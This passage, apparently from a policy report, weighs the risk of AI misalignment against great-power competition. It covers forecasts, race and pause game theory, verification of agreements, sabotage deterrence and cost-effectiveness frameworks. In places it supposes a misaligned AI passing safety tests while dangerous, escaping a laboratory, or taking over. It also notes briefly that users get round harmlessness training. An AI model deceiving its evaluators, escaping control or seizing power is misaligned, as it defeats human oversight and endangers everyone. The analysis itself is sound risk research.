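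The labels made more sense when most researchers thought advanced AI was far away, but expectations have changed quickly. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question a year later for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the date was 2047.

Forecasts from 2026 still differ by decades. The dates below from the forecasting website Metaculus are the middle dates for each question as of July. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in the spring about AI that does better than a top professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

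| Forecasters | Type of AI | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Better than top professionals | 2047 |
| Experts | Better than top professionals | 2050 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions, since the institute's was very demanding. Its two dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80 per cent likely. An expert who gave both of the typical answers would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at 40 per cent. None of these questions is about when AI could escape human control. That might happen sooner, because a system that is good at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it were bad at legal work.

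The exact date when superintelligence arrives matters less than it seems when comparing misalignment with state competition. A government would be most tempted to attack a rival that was about to build a superintelligence, and a misaligned superintelligence could take over only once somebody had built it. The worst outcomes, domination by a rival and takeover by a machine, therefore may well fall in the same years, whether the technology arrives in 2032 or 2050. State competition could also do harm earlier, such as through a war over Taiwan or an accident with an automated weapon.

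People who expect superintelligence soon can't put misalignment second just because it is remote, but they may still disagree about how likely training is to produce harmful aims, whether developers would notice in time, and whether a victorious state could keep its power for good. For example, two officials might both expect superintelligence in 2032 but rank the risks differently. One puts state competition first because she thinks tests would expose a dangerous system, while a victorious rival would rule forever. The other puts misalignment first because he thinks a capable system would pass the tests even if it were dangerous, while the rival's regime would eventually fall. Neither would change their ranking if they learned that superintelligence would arrive in 2050 instead.

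## What if reducing one risk raises the other?

A government that delays an AI system for safety tests lowers the risk of losing control of it but raises the risk of losing the race. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be. Several researchers have built models that compare the two outcomes on a single scale of payoffs.

### Winning, losing and catastrophe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing disaster for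 everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in ability.

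| | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk here. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about how capable the teams are. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to do the same.

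Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, which has no upper limit. They present a C above 1 as a departure from the older model, but the two scales are equivalent. Losing is W worse than winning and a catastrophe is 1 + C worse, so:

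e = W / (1 + C)

For example, if W = 1 and C = 4, e is 0.2. A government that starts to see a catastrophe as worse will therefore change its choices in the same way as one that starts to fear its rival less.

### When does racing pay?

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how W and C decide the matter. A state that pauses has a 20 per cent chance of winning and no chance of catastrophe. If it races, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise it has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoffs are:

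pausing: 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − W) = 1 − 0.8W

racing: 0.85 × (1 − 0.5W) − 0.15C

The state should race only if C is below 2.5W − 1. That threshold is 1.5 if the winner takes everything (W = 1), but only 0.25 if W is 0.5. In the second case, the state should pause even if a catastrophe would be only half as bad as a safe win would be good.

The example assumes that a state is safe once it pauses. That is wrong if the rival is still racing, because a system that escapes from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too. Suppose the rival wins 80 per cent of the time and 15 per cent of its wins end in catastrophe. The state that pauses then faces a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of none. Pausing still cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 to 20 per cent, but now lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. Racing pays whenever C is below 8.5W − 1:

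| Winner's advantage | Racing pays if the rival poses no danger and C is below | Racing pays if the rival's racing endangers everyone and C is below |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| W = 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

A government can therefore believe that a race might kill everyone and still join it, if its own restraint would hardly lower that chance.

The calculation changes again if the rival is willing to pause. When both pause, each has an even chance of winning and neither faces a catastrophe. A state that races alone gets an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing alone is better than pausing only if C is below 2.5W − 1, the same limit as in the simplest version. So with W = 1, a state should race whatever its rival does if C is below 1.5, and pause whatever its rival does if C is above 7.5. Between those values it should copy its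 rival, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

### Four strategic situations

Roussel and colleagues calculate the chances of winning from two further variables. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead, counting its computing power, research and wealth. Technological uncertainty is meant to represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They find four situations:

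| Situation | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both states pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both states race |

Subversion requires a clear gap between the two sides, since a large lead can make the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless. In one case that fits the paper's formulas, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and the laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. With W = 1 and C = 3, the laggard does best to race, and the leader does best to pause even though it knows the laggard is racing. If the leader raced too, its chance of winning would rise from 62 to 88 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe would also rise, from about 6 to 15 per cent.

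For evenly matched states, the formulas give these limits:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Preemption if C is below | Safe harmony if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Values of C between the two limits produce the trust situation. Higher uncertainty makes it much easier for both states to pause, but "uncertainty" is a misleading name for the variable. It only makes the result depend less on ability and on cutting corners. It doesn't cover the possibility that superintelligence is out of reach, because one of the two states always wins in the formulas.

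Roussel and colleagues make two other assumptions that favour a pause. The first is that a state that pauses and then wins runs no risk. In the simplified example with W = 1, if pausing lowered the risk only from 15 to 10 per cent, a state would gain from cheating on a mutual pause at any C up to 5.75, instead of 1.5. The second is their figure of 15 per cent, which comes from surveys in which researchers estimated the total danger from advanced AI. The figure should instead measure how much of that danger a state could remove by pausing.

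Governments act on their beliefs about C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that those beliefs are shifting in favour of a pause. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of national safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and refused a slowdown in 2026. News of more powerful AI may also persuade officials that winning matters more, which raises W along with C. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

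### Stopping when the rival may not notice

States in a real race can carry on for a while and stop later, and a state that stops has to hope that its rival notices and follows. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem with two companies, and mention in a footnote that the players could also be states. Both companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops can't restart. A company's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. While the more advanced company keeps going, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, but the danger is over once both have stopped.

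If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a specific level of technology, where the danger outweighs the extra profit even for a company whose rival has stopped for good. Either company can therefore stop there, knowing the other will follow. Competition still takes them at least as far as a company without rivals would go, and often further.

This logic is weaker when a company takes time to find out that its rival has stopped. Until the rival finds out, the company that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to a disaster. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational and know that they both are. If the delay is shorter, they do stop, though perhaps a little late, because each would like the other to stop first.

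The worst results come from distrust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company might be "crazy", meaning that it would never stop. In one of their illustrations, if time is measured in years, a race leads to disaster after one year on average. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, their formulas imply that the companies always race to disaster when each thinks its rival less than 9 per cent likely to be rational. Above about 23 per cent, two rational companies are more likely to stop than to race for ever. These thresholds are low only because the danger is so extreme. If disaster took about 22 months on average instead of 12, the 9 per cent threshold would rise to 44 per cent.

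Faster news can also do harm. If two companies plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to wait and check that the other has stopped. The sooner the news arrives, the less a company loses by waiting. Better monitoring can therefore undo a simultaneous stop before the monitoring is good enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, because knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that information about whether a rival has stopped usually makes stopping easier, since a team that knows its rival has stopped can safely do the same. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre might learn both how capable a rival is and whether it has stopped, so negotiators have to think about what inspectors report as well as what they can see.

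*Racing to Ruin* is theoretical and contains no data. Its result about stopping also depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems stay dangerous, higher risk can prolong the race, because companies that may be ruined anyway have less to lose by continuing.

### How long could an agreement last?

A pause between states might also become harder to keep over time. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on the verification of AI restraint. Gan begins with a follower that is six months behind a leader and makes most of its progress by learning what the leader has done. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

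Now suppose both countries stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. It needs 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond as the pause goes on.

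Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other cheats gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own programme and both end up with 1.0. A country does better to comply if the chance of being caught in time is at least:

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

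That is a surprisingly low requirement, but it means a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance at 32 per cent. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. In Gan's example, the cost of inspections rises from about 0.9 at the start to 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the agreement stops being worthwhile.

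| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Each side needs two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

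The dates depend too heavily on the values chosen for the model for anyone to use them to plan a treaty. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections to illustrate the argument, and took other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, unrestrained development by the leader has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks in the game, a race becomes so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival cheat than resume racing. Its threat to respond is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts little more than a day or two.

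The direction of the effect is better supported than the dates. As long as computing power grows, a secret programme can move faster the later it starts, which still holds when Gan doubles the time AI takes to develop. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035, which on these figures would need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes. In this model the two countries could also prevent this speed-up by freezing their stocks of chips, but that would deprive ordinary users of computing power too.

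### When better alignment makes other dangers worse

Every state has a reason to want alignment research, since none gains from a system that attacks its owner. But a system that reliably obeys is also more useful to a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI might take over, while aligned AGI would give whoever controls it the power to do the same.

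They find the same tension in current methods. Developers use human ratings to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone planning a poisoning as well as to a chemist. Users often get round the training for harmlessness, and a little further training can remove its effect. Another method changes a model's internal representations to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but anyone with access to those representations could use the same method to make the model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

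The trade-off isn't inevitable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment always means alignment with somebody. A system that served everyone's interests would have no reason to help one group dominate the rest, although nobody knows how to build one, and the first owner might not want to. A system might also be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to carry out a long, complicated conquest. But a partly aligned system might pose both risks, if it were obedient enough to help with one terrible attack and still capable of a takeover later.

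Alignment would usually still be worth having, as an example with invented numbers suggests. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is misaligned and takes over and, if it is aligned, a 10 per cent chance that people use it to seize power. The risk of misuse is then 8 per cent (10 per cent of the remaining 80), and the total risk is 28 per cent. If researchers halve the chance of misalignment, the risk of misuse rises to 9 per cent, but the total falls to 19 per cent. Alignment research would do harm overall only if it also made people much more likely to try to seize power, or if human tyranny were far worse than an AI takeover.

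Safer technology could also increase the risk of catastrophe by making racing more attractive. In the simplified example with W = 1 and C = 4, two states that trust each other both pause, and there is no catastrophe. Suppose researchers then lower the risk that a winner who raced causes a catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. Each state now gains by cheating on the pause for any C up to 6.5, so both race and face a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they had already been racing, the same research would have cut their risk by two-thirds. Alignment research is therefore most clearly beneficial when there is no pause that it could undermine.

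### Slowing down without losing the lead

Some policies aim to reduce both risks. In January 2026 Dario Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace if competitors slowed down too, but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei proposes that American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

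In Gan's model, the leader could halt work on making AI more capable and do safety research for 12 months before the follower caught up, which would cut the chance of a catastrophe in either country from 80 to 29 per cent. If the leader instead moved slowly throughout, using 5 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable and 25 per cent for safety, the risk would be 41 per cent. At one point, however, the follower would need only 4.5 months to catch a leader that halted.

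Slowing down in the wrong way could raise the overall risk. Gan tests a rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own programme, considered alone, from 75 to 65 per cent. But it delays the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to reach the same stage. So the chance of a catastrophe in either country rises from 80 to 97 per cent.

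Gan's favourable results also assume that once the leader finishes, it can end the danger from its rival's programme. If the rival carries on to completion, a 12-month halt leaves the total risk at 94 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a full-speed race. So slowing down while ahead may reduce the risk from misalignment only if the winner can stop other countries from building dangerous AI. Rivals fear a winner with that much power most, and some might attack to prevent that outcome.

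Better security at AI companies is a more promising way to reduce both risks. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lets the leader halt for 15 months instead of 12 and lowers the risk to 18 per cent. Security also keeps models away from terrorists. But a rival that falls further behind may take greater risks to catch up, as the laggard does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Independent evaluators could also find faults without much delay, but the company would still have to act on what they found.

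### Agreements and the US-China dialogue

A verified agreement doesn't require either country to have a lead, so it avoids some of the problems of pacing. But Gan doesn't mention that by letting inspectors into its data centres, a government may also show a rival where to attack them or how its best models work. Cooperation is also harder the closer countries are in AI capabilities, and Chinese companies are only months behind American ones.

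After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from starting a war, for example if an AI system escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks. Both governments could use it without slowing their AI programmes, so it would not put either at a disadvantage in the race.

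The dialogue does little about misalignment unless it leads to limits that each country can check. Talking may still build some of the trust that Fudenberg and Koh consider so important, since a government that is sure its rival will race has no reason to stop first. But promises alone reveal little about a rival's plans. Small commitments that require some sacrifice, such as admitting inspectors to one data centre, would reveal more.

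### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a plan of mutual sabotage for states that don't trust each other at all. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. A state might begin with spying and covert cyber attacks on a rival's project, and bomb data centres only if everything else failed.

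Deterrence, if it worked, would reduce both the risk of domination and the risk of misaligned superintelligence, because nobody would be able to rush ahead. It could also make an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's game, a country caught cheating falls back to a payoff of 1.0. If sabotage lowered that payoff to 0, a 22 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating, instead of 32 per cent.

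But a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Gan's leader responds to cheating because resuming its own programme is better than waiting. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could easily be worse than waiting, and a rival that knows this may ignore the threat. A threat of covert cyber attacks is more believable, but the attacks are easier to recover from, since engineers can restore a damaged model from a copy.

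Deterrence also depends on recognising a dangerous project in time. A state may start the war it meant to prevent if it mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for superintelligence, but it may act too late if it waits for proof. Suppose a race has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and deterrence would prevent half of all races. Deterrence would then remove at most 7.5 percentage points of risk, and it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally bad war by more than that.

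## Which inputs decide where effort should go?

A government that knows which risk is larger still has to decide how to divide its money. One rule is to spend in proportion to expected harm. Saeri and colleagues trace this rule to ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management.

An invented example shows how that rule can mislead. Suppose state competition has a 5 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and misalignment has a 2 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 5 million and 160 million, so misalignment would get 97 per cent of the money under the rule. But suppose another $100 million a year would remove 5 per cent of the risk from competition (lowering the chance from 5 to 4.75 per cent) and only 0.1 per cent of the risk from misalignment (from 2 to 1.998 per cent). Such a difference could arise because diplomats know how to set up a crisis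 hotline, for instance, whereas nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. The extra money would save 250,000 expected lives if spent on competition and 160,000 if spent on misalignment, so it should go to competition even though misalignment is 32 times as large a risk.

### Facts, estimates and choices

A decision about effort needs at least eight inputs, and few of them are facts that anyone can look up.

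| Input | Measured, estimated or chosen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Estimated | Neither catastrophe has happened, though records of past wars help with one |
| Severity weight | Chosen | Analysts can estimate deaths, but not how many deaths are as bad as lost freedom |
| Time horizon | Chosen | A five-year plan leaves out most of the danger from systems that don't exist yet |
| Reversibility | Estimated | Countries have recovered from wars, but nobody has yet lost control to a superintelligence |
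| Tractability | Estimated | Researchers can try out some measures on a small scale, but not a treaty |
| Effort already spent | Measured in principle | Analysts can count money and staff once they agree on what to include |
| Links between risks | Estimated | They depend on how rivals would react |
| Quality of evidence | Partly measured, partly chosen | Surveys show how far experts disagree, but not how cautious a government should be |

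Research may help two ministers who disagree about the probability of a takeover, but it won't help much if they disagree about whether to plan for five years or fifty.

Tractability is among the inputs with the weakest evidence. The Delphi panel was more hopeful about reducing the risk from competition than the risk from misalignment, but that is only weak evidence that the risk from competition is easier to reduce.

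### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

A common way to combine size, tractability and existing effort comes from philanthropy. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers charity, the good that an extra dollar does is the product of three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

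solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort

neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollars

If the world already spends $200 million a year on the risk from competition and $1 billion on misalignment, an extra $100 million would be a 50 per cent increase for competition but only 10 per cent for misalignment.

| | Competition | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
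| Scale: lives saved by removing 1% of the risk | 50,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Solvability: share of the risk removed by 1% more effort | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Neglectedness: increase in effort from $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| Lives saved by $100 million | 250,000 | 160,000 |

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. Suppose that doubling the budget for a risk halves what the next dollar achieves. The first extra $100 million spent on competition would save 250,000 lives, the second about 167,000 and the third 125,000. Spending $100 million on misalignment instead would save 160,000, so the government should give the first $200 million to competition and the next $100 million to misalignment. With a much larger budget, it would spend about 24 per cent of the total on competition and 76 per cent on misalignment. The best use of the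 next dollar therefore doesn't show which risk should get most of the money overall. Spending in proportion to expected harm would be right if 1 per cent more effort removed the same share of each risk.

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem deserves more effort than another if the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. The gap between 250,000 and 160,000 is only 0.4 points, so by this standard the example is a very close call.

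### Objections to the framework

The essay *Against neglectedness* points out that the middle terms of the formula cancel, so anyone who already knows that $100 million would remove 5 per cent of a risk doesn't need to know how much other people spend on it. Defenders of the formula can reply that the separate factors are easier to estimate and check than the final answer. But the formula also fails for a problem that nobody has worked on, because any effort would be an infinite percentage increase.

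The result also depends on how people define the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. "False alarms in missile-warning software" might therefore score higher than "state competition", even though the first problem is part of the second. *Evaluation frameworks* makes the related criticism that people generally choose between particular projects, not between whole causes.

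Some work does little good until it is finished. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and alignment may be similar if a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims is as deadly as one with very wrong aims. If success takes 100 steps, each step is worth the same, so the money other people have already spent is no reason to avoid the problem. The same could apply to a treaty that works only if both rivals sign.

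Counting effort is also misleading when people work against each other. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate campaigners who promote nuclear power and others who oppose it. Their efforts may cancel out, but the formula counts both as progress. Similarly, if one AI company lobbied for a slowdown and another lobbied against it, an analyst who added up their budgets would conclude that the problem was getting plenty of attention.

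Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes how, over the past decade, the large philanthropic funder has come to give more weight to a problem's importance and somewhat less to its tractability, which it found hard to predict. For example, its early support for campaigns to build more housing looked unpromising but later contributed to major legal changes in New York and California. This weighting would favour misalignment in the invented example. But tractability still matters when it is hard to judge. A better reason to fund a problem that looks intractable is that early work may reveal whether it is.

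### Which assumptions reverse the order?

A sensitivity analysis tests which changes to the inputs would alter the conclusion. The table below shows how much each input in the example would have to change, with the others fixed, before the next $100 million should go to misalignment.

| Input | Value in the example | Misalignment should get the money if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe from competition | 5% | Below 3.2% |
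| Deaths in that catastrophe | 100 million | Below 64 million |
| Share of the competition risk removed | 5% | Below 3.2% |
| Chance of a misalignment catastrophe | 2% | Above 3.1% |
| Lives lost in that catastrophe | 8 billion | Above 12.5 billion |
| Share of the misalignment risk removed | 0.1% | Above 0.16% |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, changing any one of them by a factor of about 1.6 would be enough to change the ranking. The inputs to worry about are those that could easily be wrong by that much. Unlike world population, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is one of these, since Joe Carlsmith's low and high estimates differed by a factor of about 400. The share of that risk the money removes is another. If it is 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the money saves 320,000 lives and misalignment comes first.

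Small errors in several inputs can also combine to reverse the order. If the chance of a catastrophe is 4 per cent from competition and 2.6 per cent from misalignment, the money saves 200,000 lives if spent on competition and 208,000 if spent on misalignment. Neither change alone would reverse the order.

Counting future generations can also put misalignment ahead of competition, but only if the loss from extinction exceeds 12.5 billion lives. With 100 million births a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, extinction counts as about 11 billion lives, so competition still comes first. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, extinction counts as 108 billion lives, and $100 million spent on misalignment saves the equivalent of 2.16 million lives.

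That calculation assumes that people always recover from a catastrophe caused by competition. If 1 in 100 such catastrophes also ended humanity's future, the same money spent on the risk from competition would save the equivalent of 2.75 million lives, and that risk would rank first again. For any large weight on future people, the ranking depends on whether that chance is above or below about 0.8 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

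Links between the risks matter just as much. Suppose that easing the race also gives developers time for safety tests, and so reduces the misalignment risk by 0.05 per cent. That would save 80,000 lives on top of the 250,000, enough to put competition ahead even if alignment work is twice as effective as in the original example. But if "working on competition" means helping one country win the race, it may make misalignment more likely. A rise of 0.1 per cent in that risk would cause 160,000 deaths, leaving a net gain of only 90,000 lives. Including these links would therefore raise the estimate for people who put state competition first because they fear the race, and lower it for those who do so because they fear losing.

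### When is it worth finding out more?

Further research is valuable for this decision only if it might change what the government does. Suppose nobody knows whether spending $100 million on alignment would remove 0.05 or 0.15 per cent of the misalignment risk. It would save 80,000 lives in the first case and 240,000 in the second. Spending the same amount on reducing the risk from competition between states would save 250,000 lives. The government would do better to choose that in both cases, so finding out which figure is right would not help it decide.

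Suppose the share is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, so without more information the government should choose competition and save 250,000 lives. If it could learn the true share first, it would choose alignment half the time, saving 320,000 lives, and competition the other half, saving 250,000. It would save 285,000 lives on average, or 35,000 more. If every $100 million saved the same number of lives, the government could spend up to 12 per cent of its budget on finding out the share and still save more lives on average than it would without knowing.

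Real studies are less reliable than that. One that gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time would be worthless here, because even after a favourable result, alignment work would save an average of only 240,000 lives and the government would still choose work on competition between states. A study that is right 80 per cent of the time would change the decision, but the average gain would be only 3,000 lives per $100 million. A government may therefore do better to pay for one good test of whether alignment methods work than for several more opinion surveys.

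### Actions that do well under several rankings

A government that can't learn enough in time can look for measures that do reasonably well whichever view is right. Better security at AI companies may be one, since it makes models harder for rival states to steal and may also make it harder for a misaligned system to escape. Suppose $100 million spent on security removes 2.5 per cent of the competition risk and 0.06 per cent of the misalignment risk. The table below gives the lives saved if the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is lower or higher than 2 per cent.

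| Chance of a misalignment catastrophe | Competition only | Alignment only | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 40,000 | 149,000 |
| 2% | 250,000 | 160,000 | 221,000 |
| 8% | 250,000 | 640,000 | 509,000 |
| Average | 250,000 | 280,000 | 293,000 |
| Largest shortfall from the best option | 390,000 | 210,000 | 131,000 |

Security is not the best option in any row, but it has the highest average if the three chances are equally plausible. It also limits the damage from a wrong guess. If the chance turns out to be 8 per cent, a government that spends the money only on competition saves 390,000 fewer lives than it could have. With security, the worst shortfall for any of the three chances is 131,000.

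A measure that helps with both risks can still be a poor compromise. If security removed only 2 per cent of the first risk and 0.05 per cent of the second, its average would fall to 240,000, the lowest of the three.

Another approach is to divide the work. 80,000 Hours notes that one person can concentrate on only one or two problems, while a large group should usually spread out over several. A government can fund both diplomats and alignment researchers. It would have reason to do so even without uncertainty, because each additional dollar spent on either kind of work achieves less than the one before.

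### How much to spend altogether

Nobody has to settle the order to ask whether the total is too small. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best level of spending for a society that cares only about people alive today. In his model, the ratio of spending on prevention to ordinary consumption is:

effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

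His cautious figures are 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, which multiply to 1.8 per cent. The 0.01 means that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level. The 180 is $10 million, a standard American value for a life, divided by one person's yearly consumption. Under the main assumptions of his full model, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of national income for about ten years. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent, or nearly $300 billion a year for the United States, is justified in most of the cases he tries.

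The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones's main assumption is that spending one year's entire national income would remove half of the avoidable risk. By his approximate formula, the best level of spending would drop to zero if that spending removed less than about a sixth. He has no data on the true share, so he tries values from zero to 99 per cent. Even the total amount worth spending therefore depends on how tractable the risk is.

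Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue for much higher spending without counting future generations. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They think an appeal to future people would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject those sacrifices. Governments may therefore not need to consider the welfare of future people to decide to spend more, but considering it could still affect which risk they spend the next dollar on.

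### Where effort goes now

Companies' public documents provide some evidence on existing effort. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, and from another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, for any mention of the 24 risks in the Delphi study.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
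| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
| Power centralization | 0% |

About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Even among the 13 largest companies that develop general-purpose AI, only two mentioned misalignment, while 11 mentioned discrimination. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the Delphi experts considered most severe than other risks.

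This is only weak evidence that misalignment and competition are neglected, because a company can work on a risk without publicising it, or publicise it and do nothing. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported some action on AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for. The sample also omits three of the companies where work on misalignment matters most, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because they had no publicly traded shares. Some companies may not mention competitive dynamics because they might then have to admit that they were releasing products too fast. Others, such as supermarkets and oil companies, may not see the race as theirs to address.

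Standard reports would help, especially if companies had to say what they are doing about each risk. The researchers cite climate policy as a precedent. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies.

Analysts would still have to decide what counts as effort. A defence ministry's AI programme might count as protection against a rival or as part of the race. A company that trains its chatbot to follow instructions may be making a better product, doing alignment research, or both. Either risk could look neglected under the same budgets, depending on how analysts classify the spending.

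### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Attention is a kind of effort too, and some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw it away from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* whose title begins, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias, others read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

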